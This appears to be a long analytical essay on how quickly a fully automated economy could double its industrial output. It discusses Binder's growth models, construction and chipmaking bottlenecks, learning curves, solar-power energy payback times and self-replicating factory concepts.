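As an economy grows, it has to mine poorer ores. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Binder estimates that it would fall to 0.25% by the time the economy was five times its present size, and producing a tonne of copper would then take twice as much mining equipment. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most wiring long before that. Iron, which a fast-growing economy needs most, is plentiful. In all, poorer metal ores reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02.

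Oil is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. If oil and gas took five times as much equipment to extract, growth in the emergency case would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. An economy run entirely on solar power and four-hour batteries would grow at 0.45 at the costs expected for 2030, and one run on nuclear power would grow at 0.50. The solar figure is too high, because four hours of storage does not last a night.

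The energy needed to build a power source also limits how fast industry can grow. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* points out that an economy powered by such panels could not grow faster than this ten-day period allows, even if everything else were free.

The 0.59 in the table assumes only that mining, including oil and gas, takes twice as much capital as today. Binder uses this increase to account for both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, and it lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70. The estimates for solar and nuclear power are well below that. A doubling time of 1.2 years therefore looks reasonable for the first doubling or two, while oil lasts. After that, Binder expects a doubling time closer to two years at today's production costs.

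### How delays slow growth

Suppose an economy's capital could reproduce itself at a rate v if new capital started work immediately. If it instead starts after a delay of T years, the capital entering service today comes from a time when the economy was smaller by a factor of exp(gT). Growth then satisfies

g × exp(gT) = v

For v = 0.8, the equation gives:

| Delay | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Unfinished capital per $1 in use |
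|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | – |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months | $0.35 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | $0.63 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | $1.12 |
| 3 years | 0.31 | 27 months | $1.56 |

A delay before new capital starts operating slows growth but doesn't stop it. With a two-year delay, the economy still doubles in less than two years, even though more than half of all capital is not yet in operation.

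Delays matter far more when capital can reproduce itself quickly. If v were ten times as high, at 8 a year, the economy would double in about a month with no delay and in three and a half months with a six-month delay. To double every month despite that delay, the economy would need capital that could make its own equivalent every 16 hours.

Binder gives structures and equipment separate delays, since each makes up about half of the capital. The average delay between installing materials and opening the factory is about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually. Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The six months correspond to a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

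Longer construction times slow growth less than one might expect. If the average delay is two years for structures, which corresponds to about four years of construction, and just over a month for equipment, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.48 before counting the extra mining costs. At that rate, the economy doubles in 17 months.

These delays include only the time after the money has been spent. They leave out waits for permits and grid connections, which tie up little capital, so a planner who applied years ahead would lose almost no growth to them. But applying that early would require forecasting demand several doublings ahead, and today's chipmakers hesitate to forecast even one.

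### If people consume part of the output

So far the economy has reinvested everything, but its owners would presumably want to enjoy some of the output. A standard model of saving, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, gives

g = (v − ρ) / η

where v is now the Von Neumann growth rate, ρ is how much people discount the future each year, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Binder gets 0.32 a year for the emergency case, a doubling every 2.2 years, and 0.57 for the 168-hour case. These results imply an η of about 1.5 and a ρ of about 10% a year, which is high but might suit people who feared a catastrophe.

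How much people would reinvest depends heavily on η. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common value was 1 and the average was 1.35. With an η of 1 and a low ρ, people would reinvest nearly everything.

In a simpler example, Binder assumes that the economy reinvests half its output and calculates that it doubles every 20 months. This figure seems to be based on the growth rate before mining costs and delays. Half of the 0.59 annual rate, which includes them, gives a doubling time of about 28 months.

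Binder argues that competition would keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries can each grow at 0.8 a year and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the output of the second after two years. This gives rival states a strong reason to reinvest. That reason would be weaker if they agreed to limits, or if one country was so far ahead that it had no serious rival.

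### A check against other countries

The United States might have had an unusually favourable mix of industries, so Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with OECD data for 18 countries. The results for Ireland and the United Kingdom look unreliable, because multinationals that shift profits to Ireland inflate its measured output and the United Kingdom's capital figures appear to be faulty. Without those two countries, the growth rates range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. An economy growing at these rates would double in 1 to 1.8 years.

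The US figure in this comparison is 0.54, lower than the 0.61 from the national tables, because the OECD data has only 45 sectors. Broad sectors mix industries that need little capital with ones that need a lot, so the calculation can't give more weight to those that reproduce quickly. Finer data would probably raise other countries' rates a little too.

The check shows that the result does not depend on something specific to America. It is less informative about chips, because the list leaves out China, Taiwan and South Korea.

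### How far the assumptions hold

Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". That is about right, because the calculation gives the fastest possible growth for an economy that has already automated all labour and has the best mix of industries. Today's economy has far too little heavy industry and would take years to reach that mix.

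The calculation assumes full automation of mines, factories, power plants and construction, but not of hospitals or schools. Some industrial jobs may be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people had to keep doing one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. At 1.2 years per doubling, that would take about five years. This works only if the freed workers can learn the remaining tasks. If people still had to polish mirrors for EUV tools, which perhaps a thousand people can do, having many former truck drivers available would not help much.

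The calculation assumes the production methods of 2017, which engineers designed around human workers and wages. Binder considers the result conservative because a robot economy could rearrange its factories and would gain from producing on a larger scale. This is convincing for factories, but for energy, fixed methods make the result look too good at first because the tables describe an economy that still has cheap oil.

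Binder uses Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 operations per second for a human-level worker. At that rate, a server with eight H100s would replace 130 employees and cost $425,000, including its share of the data center, or about $3,300 per employee. This assumes that the chips run at their full rated speed. Chips running language models perhaps reach 5% to 30% of that speed, the range Epoch AI assumed, so the true cost could be three to 20 times as high. It could also be much lower, because current models do useful work with far fewer operations per second than Carlsmith's estimate.

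By the series' own figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would lower the emergency growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, lengthening the doubling time from about 10 months to 18. Binder's statement that such a rise would not affect growth significantly understates this effect, though growth would still be extremely fast by today's standards.

None of this applies to emulations at the level of spiking neurons, which need about $2 billion of chips each. Working without rest, one emulation would replace four or five employees who together earn about $300,000 a year. Even if the chips lasted ten years, replacing them would cost $200 million a year, so an economy that relied on such workers would shrink.

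The calculation has 398 sectors, but the data on how much capital each one needs covers only about 70 broader industries. A chip fab therefore counts as an average electronics plant, though it needs much more equipment per dollar of output and takes longer to build. The table also measures goods in dollars, so a shortage of EUV tools looks the same as a shortage of other machinery in the same sector.

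The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, but Thomas finds that 12.9% of the goods and services that US manufacturers use up come from abroad. The country also imports its EUV tools and most of its advanced chips, and the model treats both as if American industry could make them with the same inputs and equipment as its other machinery and electronics. These products are a small part of total output, so an error in their cost would barely change the overall growth rate, but a shortage of them would leave too few AI workers to run the rest of the economy.

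## The first doublings, and whether chipmaking would hold them back

A fully automated economy could double about once a year only if its industries were already in the right proportions, and today's are far from it. Primary metals such as steel make up 0.6% of output in the United States. At the Von Neumann growth rate they would make up nearly 7%, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and machinery's share would have to grow even more. Much of today's output is services and consumer goods, which can't be used to build power plants. The economy would first have to make more machine tools and steel, and it has few machines for making them.

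### How long the first doubling takes

Suppose investors put a share s of GDP each year into a fully automated industry, which reinvests all its output and so grows at a rate g. If each dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, the automated industry matches the rest of the economy after

T = ln(1 + g × k / s) / g

years. With g at 0.6 and k at 3, investing 13% of GDP gives a first doubling in 4.5 years. That is roughly what the United States now invests in structures, equipment and housing. Investing only 0.1% of GDP gives a first doubling in 12.5 years. The wait less than triples when investment falls 130-fold, because most of the capital comes from reinvestment.

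Binder also modelled the transition in more detail, with 71 industries. At each moment a planner chooses how much of each industry's capacity to use and which new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and the supply of each good has to cover every use of it. Consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today. Whether the planner's final goal is electricity or shoes, the quickest route over many years is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and turn to the goal near the end, a result economists call the turnpike theorem.

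Machinery and metals double within months in this model because they start small. Utilities, mainly electricity, take longest because they are already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder measures the size of the whole economy by utilities, since all production needs energy. The table shows how many years each doubling of utilities takes if new capital can be used immediately.

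| Case | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as now | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Robots and computing priced in, plants run as now | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Robots and computing priced in, plants run day and night | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Longer running hours save almost two years on the first doubling, partly because they raise output before anyone builds anything new. By the third doubling, the mix of industries is close to ideal and the economy grows at nearly its maximum rate.

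Delays and consumption lengthen these times. The next table shows the years to the first doubling, and the further years to the second, with plants running day and night.

| Share of output reinvested | No delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| At most 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| At most 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

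Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. The second doubling takes about half as long as the first if people reinvest half of output, and about 60% as long if they reinvest 30%. The top row is hard to imagine outside a war, because consumption stays at today's level while output multiplies. Without delays, reinvestment in that row approaches 90% of output by the fourth year. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, so even the middle row would be a big change.

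Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most. Much of the surplus capital is housing, which is little use for building factories, and people are still using most of the rest.

The model assumes that AI and robots can do every job from the first day, in an economy with the proportions of 2017. Learning to build automated factories would take time, which would lengthen the first doubling. But companies will probably have built many more robots and machine tools before AI can do every job, and that would shorten it.

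These results are hard to reconcile with another forecast by Davidson and Hadshar. They argue in a research note for Forethought that AI instructing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots take over. But in Binder's fastest case, with all labour automated and no delays, energy output takes almost five years to grow eightfold. A tenfold rise would therefore have to come from production methods that use much less energy and equipment. Binder's model leaves out such improvements.

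### Robots and the chips that control them

If plants run day and night, Binder's model projects about 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Denain and Rivière (2026) studied the supply side for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, using the growth of similar products, factory construction times and the availability of parts. Binder cites Epoch AI's finding that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged, with doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established kinds of robot.

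If the number of robots in Binder's model doubles during the fourth year, factories make about 10 million that year, which is in the middle of Epoch AI's range. The comparison is a reasonable check on the early years, but it cannot confirm the hundreds of millions of robots that follow, which depend on the whole economy having grown.

Shulman calculated that car factories could supply the robot bodies. Todd makes a similar calculation in *How quickly could robots scale up?* and notes that car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War.

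Each robot also needs computing in a data center, because Binder's robots have no computers of their own and are controlled by AI models there. By Binder's figures, eight H100s running at full rated speed can control 30 robots. At a more realistic 5% to 30% of that speed, 20 million robots would need 18 to 107 million H100s, and 300 million robots would need 270 million to 1.6 billion. The earlier forecast's middle case for 2030 was a world stock of 680 million H100-equivalents, so chips would probably not hold back the first robots but could hold back later ones.

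### The objection about advanced chips

A reader commenting on the first part of Binder's series thought that advanced chip production might be the hardest thing to double, and that doubling it every year with current technology could be tricky. The reader still did not expect chips to prevent fast growth.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are "not that large a fraction of the physical capital required", even if they cost far more than expected. Binder added that a planner could make up for long lead times by making the chip sector larger. The critic answered that this depends on whether massive spending can speed up such a complex sector. Chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first.

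Binder's point about lead times is right for an economy that has been growing for a while. If the economy doubles every year and a fab takes three years to build, seven times as much fab capacity must be under construction as in operation. If working fabs were 1% of all capital, the unfinished ones would add another 7%, which would slow growth only a little.

But builders have to start those fabs three years before the economy needs them. Unless construction gets faster, the only fabs that can open in the first three years after full automation are those already under construction when it happens, however much anyone spends. Spending can therefore offset long lead times much better in the later doublings than in the first.

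The small cost of chips is also weak evidence that they will be plentiful. Suppose the first chips could run ten times as many automated workers as industry needs. If industry doubles every year while chip output and the stock of chips grow 25% a year, about as fast as the planned number of EUV tools, the surplus lasts 4.9 years (ln 10 / ln(2/1.25)). That is close to the critic's guess of a bottleneck after the fourth doubling.

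Binder's model would not show such a shortage, because it counts EUV tools as ordinary machinery, which doubles within months. Isaacs (2025) told the US Senate Finance Committee that a typical fab has 1,200 manufacturing tools, each costing millions of dollars. They come in more than 50 types, and most contain hundreds or thousands of subsystems, such as lasers and optics. A shortage of one type can stop a new fab from opening even if the other types are plentiful. Binder acknowledged in the same exchange that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

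### Which delays automation could shorten

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab is much more pessimistic than Binder. The engineer's post, *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, considers AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. Even with humanoid robots, the engineer expects capacity for advanced chips to grow only 17–18% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%. The engineer, who wrote the post with a lot of help from an AI model, calls this estimate a guess.

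The post is more useful for its list of delays. The next table combines them with the construction and wafer times given earlier.

| Step | Time today | What automation could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a fab | 2–3 years | Planning, labour shortages, idle nights and weekends | About a month for concrete to reach full strength |
| Assembling an EUV tool and setting it up | 7–9 months | Assembly, alignment, training of specialists | Weeks or months of test running |
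| Debugging a new process | 1–2 years | Finding the causes of defects | Repeated runs of real wafers |
| Making a wafer | 10–15 weeks | Waiting for a free machine, if the fab buys spare ones | Thousands of physical and chemical steps |

**Construction** could be shortened the most. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* reports that many fab projects in the United States and Europe have to use workers with little experience of building fabs, which slows construction. Robots could all have the skills of the best crews. Concrete accounts for only about a month of the two to three years, so curing time alone would not make fabs take years to build.

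**Debugging** is harder to speed up. If each round of changes needs a full run of wafers, one to two years leaves time for only about three to ten rounds in a row. AI could analyse each round almost instantly and try many changes at once, but would still have to wait for the wafers. The engineer points out that a change at one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later, and that some faults appear only in volume production. A fab that copies an existing one can start with settings that already work, so expanding production of today's chips could skip much of the debugging.

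The time it takes to process a wafer barely limits an economy that doubles every year. If processing takes three months, a fab whose output doubles annually has to start 19% more wafers than it finishes at any given time (2^0.25 = 1.19).

**Tool speed** is a different kind of limit, because more labour does not make an EUV tool expose wafers faster. Unless the tools improve, doubling output takes twice as many of them. Like the whole economy, chipmaking starts with few toolmakers compared with the tools already in use. Under ASML's plans, about 535 EUV tools will be installed at the end of 2028, and ASML will ship 110 that year. If automation then let ASML double its shipments every year, the installed number would still take 1.7 years to double, and the next doubling would take another 1.3.

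Whether ASML could double its shipments every year depends heavily on its suppliers. Robots might learn to polish and measure mirrors as well as the few specialists at Zeiss, but Zeiss would also need more polishing, coating and measuring machines, which other companies would have to make. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise notes that automating the final assembly of a fab would bring results much sooner than automating "the machines that make the machines that make the EUV machines".

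The Samsung engineer argues that robots would add little because fabs already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair. That is a good argument about running a fab, but growth depends on building fabs and tools, and people still do much of that work. The forecast also covers only two to three years, and most fabs that will open in that time are already under construction. It is little guide to the fourth or fifth year, when a chip shortage would matter most to Binder's economy.

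The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from about 65 EUV tools a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML now plans to reach about 110 in that time without such automation. This is a good test because an increase to more than 200 would show that organisation and skill had been the main limits.

### How far older chips could substitute

In another comment under Binder's post, a reader asked whether the problem was chips in general or only the most advanced ones, since production on older processes should be easier to expand. Older processes could help an automated economy more than they help AI companies today. Robots could build the simpler DUV tools in large numbers, and the extra electricity that older chips use would matter less if power plants were multiplying too.

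China has made good chips without EUV. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* compared the same processor core in two phone chips, one that China's SMIC made on a 7 nm process without EUV and one that Samsung made on a 4 nm process. Speed and power use were about equal, partly because Samsung's process had problems. But a phone core is a small part of one chip, so the comparison does not test Patel's point that large models lose much more speed when they have to run across many weaker chips.

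Huawei's Horinger data center gives a better idea of how much extra power older chips would need for AI. It draws 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.9 at Colossus 2. If older chips needed 2.3 times as much power for the same computing, a little over one extra doubling of electricity supply would make up the difference. In Binder's model, that is a delay of two or three years after the first doubling.

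The loss would vary between kinds of mind. Fast language models depend on quick links between powerful chips. Emulations at the level of spiking neurons need so much memory that most of their processors' speed goes unused. Slower processors would therefore do almost as well if the links between them were fast enough, but the emulations would still need as much memory. Memory makers produced all their DRAM without EUV tools until about 2020, so they could expand production without those tools, though each wafer would hold fewer bits.

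### When minds and industry grow at different rates

The number of digital minds can at first double faster than industry as a whole. Data centers make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so their share can initially rise quickly without taking much from anything else. In the middle case for 2030, the world's AI hardware grows 17-fold in four years even though people still do most of the building, while electricity in Binder's model takes about four years to double once.

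The order could reverse later. If a shortage of EUV tools or memory held growth in chip output to 25% a year, industry could keep growing faster than that for a while by using less computing per machine. A robot arm that repeats one movement needs very little, and fabs already move wafers with simple, specialised machines. A planner who wanted as many factories as possible would save chips for the work that needs them most, while maximising the number of digital minds would require putting far more of the economy into chipmaking than Binder's growth-maximising mix does.

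### Better chips and more chips

More digital minds could speed up the supply of hardware. Forethought describes two feedback loops that could do this, besides AI improving its own software. In the *chip technology* loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories make better chips, which run more AI researchers. In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, whose chips control more robots.

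The chip technology loop is faster than the chip production loop, which has to wait for new fabs that now take years to build. A fab can often start making a new design immediately, and the first chips come out about three months later. Changes to the manufacturing process take months to introduce. New EUV technology takes longer still, because ASML has to build the tools and fabs have to install them. A design that doubles the computing from each wafer adds as much as doubling the number of wafers, but could do so years earlier.

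Each loop speeds up over time if doubling its input more than doubles its output. According to Forethought, each past doubling of research on computer hardware produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. Forethought gives the chip technology loop about a 65% chance of accelerating on its own and the chip production loop about 80%, but stresses that these numbers are very rough.

The chip technology loop is probably weaker than the past record suggests, because past research relied on laboratories, test wafers and experimental tools as well as researchers, and AI would at first multiply only the researchers. Forethought accepts that this lowers the return but still expects it to exceed one doubling. The case for the production loop is simpler, since twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, as long as the supply of materials and tools keeps up.

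Money would probably be available for both. 80,000 Hours expects chips that can do a knowledge worker's job to attract trillions of dollars of investment.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. At the recent rate of improvement, 1.4-fold a year, this would take 16 years. If AI research doubled efficiency every six months, it would take less than four years.

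For chip production, they assume that AI uses 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and could raise its share about a hundredfold, to 10–30%. AI data centers have since grown so much that their computing equipment could already draw about 1%, which leaves three to five doublings before AI reaches 10–30%. After that, more chips would need more power plants, which are the slowest part of Binder's economy to double.

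## Whether new technology could cut doubling times to months or weeks

With today's methods, a fully automated economy could double about once a year. This assumes that technology stays fixed, an assumption Binder expects to fail within a few doublings, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones and would invent better methods. Several authors have estimated how short doubling times could then become. Most of their figures are upper limits on the growth rate rather than forecasts, and actual growth could be much slower.

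### Learning curves for robots

Products usually get cheaper by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern that economists call a learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar apply this to robots. If a robot becomes twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. They collected these estimates for other products and sectors:

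| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

From this, Forethought concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

The evidence is thin. The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy come from a study of how much research, rather than production, it takes to raise productivity. One reader suggested that chip costs fall 20–30% with each doubling of production. At that rate, costs would take two or three doublings to halve, instead of 0.2.

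Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, the next three nine months and the next three four and a half months. After 5.6 years and 12 doublings, industry is 4,096 times its original size, and the next doubling takes 23 days. The result changes a lot with the learning curve:

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Years until it drops below a month | Growth by then |
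|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 16-fold |
| 3 | 5.6 | 4,096-fold |
| 5 | 9.4 | about a million-fold |

If the middle case continued, industry would become infinitely large after six years, so the curve must break down at some point.

Rapid doubling could break down early, because robots are only part of what has to double. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so that total can double quickly, but the total amount of steel ever made will take much longer to double because steelmakers have produced it on a huge scale for more than a century. Forethought accepts that growth would slow if some other kind of equipment had a worse learning curve and no good substitute.

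A critic in the comments raised Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If a tenth of the work of reproducing industry never got faster, a one-year doubling time could not fall below five weeks, however fast the rest became.

### Land and materials

The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. Growing that 4,096-fold would take 74,000 terawatts, but Binder's figures imply that solar panels covering all the world's land would supply only about 6,000. That is enough for about eight doublings from today's rate, and in the middle case each doubling would still take three months at that point. To double every month, industry would have to produce about 12 times as much from each unit of energy, or find a source other than solar panels on land.

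Davidson and Hadshar are more optimistic. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 10^14 robots at 100 watts each, a billion times the number of humanoid robots made so far. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings, enough to bring the doubling time down to hours on their median learning curve. But they ignore how large the rest of industry already is. Starting from today's total energy use, 5% of sunlight allows only nine doublings, which would cut a one-year doubling time to six and a half weeks.

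An automated industry that began at a hundredth of the size of today's economy could double six or seven times before matching it, but during those doublings it would add little to the world's experience of making steel or cement.

Materials look less restrictive at first. Binder designed a very light solar power system and compared its material needs with known deposits. Reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, but seawater contains more iodine, and designs without caesium should be possible. Copper would run short later, unless aluminium replaced it. The system needs 884 million tonnes of copper for every 1,000 terawatts, so the world's estimated resources of 1,500 million tonnes would be enough for about 1,700 terawatts, or six doublings of today's energy use.

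Land would also limit the number of minds. At the earlier figure of 12 emulations per gigawatt of B300 chips, 6,000 terawatts could run 72 million emulations at the level of spiking neurons, fewer than the population of Germany. The same power could run 120 trillion instances of Kimi K2.6.

### Faster growth with known methods

Industry could also grow faster without inventing anything. Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap, and an automated economy would reverse both conditions. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster such an economy could grow if it chose its methods again:

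| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2017, with the shortest realistic delays | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Also without anything that serves only human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour per machine | 1.28–1.41 | About 6 months |
| The best methods since 1947, with all the changes above except more labour per machine | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

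Removing human workers from factories eliminates the need for offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Offices account for the largest saving. Binder is most confident about this change.

Better management could raise output. The best plants in an industry make about 50% more than average plants from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap, which would speed up growth only a little.

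Fast growth makes it worthwhile to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, as in Hanson's em economy. If output doubles every year, it grows more than a billion-fold in the 30 years a durable machine might last. The limits Binder uses for each kind of equipment are an AI model's engineering estimates and are not based on measurements.

Robots and computing would do a human worker's job for about 8% of the current wage. Industries could then use more labour and fewer specialised machines. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because economists have measured how companies respond to small changes in wages, not to a fall of more than 90%.

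If labour were free, the American economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as today's. A steel mill from 1947, for example, employed far more people than a modern one but needed less equipment for each tonne of steel. Binder found 97 sectors whose products are similar enough to compare across the decades, and used a computer to choose the best methods from five different years.

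Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Like the one-year figure, it is the maximum for an economy that is already fully automated and has the best mix of industries. It also assumes that automation eliminates all regulatory delays and cuts most production times to a third. A wafer that now takes 90 days to make would take 30, which allows about ten hours for each of 70 masks, compared with the usual 24 to 36.

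A reader who had made a cruder estimate argued that smaller machines could make growth even faster. By this argument, many machines work N times as fast if they are N times smaller, so an economy of machines a fifth of normal size might double in about five weeks. It could switch to full-sized goods once it had grown enough. The reader acknowledged that ovens and electric motors do not follow this rule. Chipmaking would probably be another exception, since a smaller lithography machine would still need the same wavelength of light and equally precise mirrors. The five-week figure is therefore a rough estimate for simple machine shops and does not apply to a whole economy that runs on advanced chips.

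### How fast solar power could reproduce itself

Binder then asks how fast physics allows an economy to grow, starting with energy. The growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the power system's *energy payback time*, which is how long the system takes to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

If an electrified economy builds its power plants from present-day solar panels, its power sector has a payback time of about 1.6 years. This limits the economy's growth rate to at most 1 / 1.6, or about 0.64 a year, a doubling every 13 months. No other sector limits growth as tightly. In a comment on Davidson and Hadshar's note, one reader argued that this limit rules out much faster growth. Another replied that no law of physics requires the payback time to be a year.

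Binder's design supports that reply. Most of a solar panel's mass protects it for decades outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, panels only have to last about a year, so they can be much lighter:

- The panel is a thin plastic film that unrolls across the ground and that robots fasten with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a material that absorbs sunlight well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and delivers 40 watts on average.
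- Iron-air batteries store power for the night by turning iron ore into metal and letting it rust again. They waste almost half the energy but use very cheap material.
- Bare aluminium cables carry the power up to 1,000 kilometres.

Making the whole system takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt it delivers. One watt is one joule per second, so the system needs 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, to deliver as much energy as was used to make it.

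That figure leaves out the factories that make the panels, cables and batteries. If factories last for decades, the energy that went into building them adds little to each product. In a fast-growing economy, however, the average factory is young and has made few products. Binder therefore calculates

g × (E + g × K) = 1

where g is the growth rate per day and E is the payback time without factories. K measures how much energy the factories tie up. To calculate it, Binder multiplies each production step's share of the payback time by how long the equipment takes to process as much energy as it took to build, then adds up the results. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules to build and makes aluminium worth 62 terajoules a year, so it breaks even after about 16 days. With E at 10.4 days and K at 154 days squared, g is 0.054 a day, and the system could double every 13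 days at most.

The next table shows four versions of the system. The last column includes the time it takes to process materials and build the factories.

| Design | Payback time without factories | Shortest doubling time with factories | With delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
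| 1,000 km of cable, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km of cable, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

If transport and waiting take up to 12 days at each link in the supply chain, the doubling time would be about ten days to a month. Even if the factories needed as much capital as today's, the system with cables and storage could double in 32 days, before counting delays.

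These numbers show that energy alone need not stop industry from doubling in weeks, but industry may still be unable to grow that fast. Some of the parts are unproven. The catalyst in the batteries, for example, has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would have to last a year. An AI model estimated that most of the factories would take two to three weeks to build, and none more than five. One of these factories is a fab for silicon power devices, which is simpler than a processor fab, but chip fabs now take two to three years to build.

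Better technology could shorten the payback time further, but chemistry sets a minimum for the energy needed to turn ore into metal. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Even if every material were made with the minimum energy, the payback time of the full system would be about three days.

Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but that vehicles, robots and chips could limit it more than energy does. They have much longer supply chains, and their limits are harder to work out from basic physics. In one of Binder's models of today's technology, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then become the limit.

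### Closure and the lunar factory

A self-reproducing factory's *closure* is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. A factory with full closure needs only raw materials and energy from outside. A factory with partial closure must also import the parts and materials it cannot make.

As Freitas and Gilbreath report in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), NASA held a summer study in 1980 on automation in space. One chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), proposes a lunar factory that people could reprogram from a distance and that could build copies of itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a version that grows outward from a 100-ton "seed":

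1. Paving robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a flat foundation of basalt slabs.
2. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and haul it inside.
3. A chemical plant separates the soil into useful elements.
4. A workshop turns these into parts, tools and electronic components.
5. An assembly plant builds the parts into new machines, which enlarge the factory.

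Showing that such a factory had full closure would require a list of all its parts, down to the screws and springs, and a way to make each one. Nobody has built such a factory, but Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, in *Self-replicating systems*, worked out the mathematics of its growth and outlined a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate it.

Freitas and Zachary also describe an earlier thought experiment by von Neumann that leaves this problem out. A machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape to assemble a copy of itself. A factory where robots assemble robots is similar, because other companies supply the parts. The Japanese company FANUC announced such a factory in 1980, with about 100 supervisors and hardly any other staff. The factory automated assembly, but the number of robots still depended on demand and on suppliers.

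Factories that copy themselves but need some imported parts can keep growing exponentially only if the supply of imports grows exponentially too. Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 99% of its own mass, so each copy needs one ton of imports. After ten doublings there are 1,024 factories, and the next doubling needs 1,024 tons. If suppliers can deliver only 50 tons a year, the number of factories can rise by only 50 a year, however fast each one works.

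*Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) uses the word "vitamins" for materials that a self-replicating machine has to import. It argues that designers can achieve closure, where the machine needs no imports, only by using fewer kinds of materials, parts and processes. Advanced chips are very far from this ideal because making them takes so many steps and specialised tools.

A factory could make 99.9% of its own mass and still need imported chips to run, because chips weigh so little. On Earth, those would come from the existing chip industry. Suppose there were initially enough chips to control a thousand times as many machines as automated industry had. If industry then doubled every month while the stock of chips grew 25% a year, the surplus would last only about ten months. Older chipmaking processes would also help, since they need fewer kinds of equipment.

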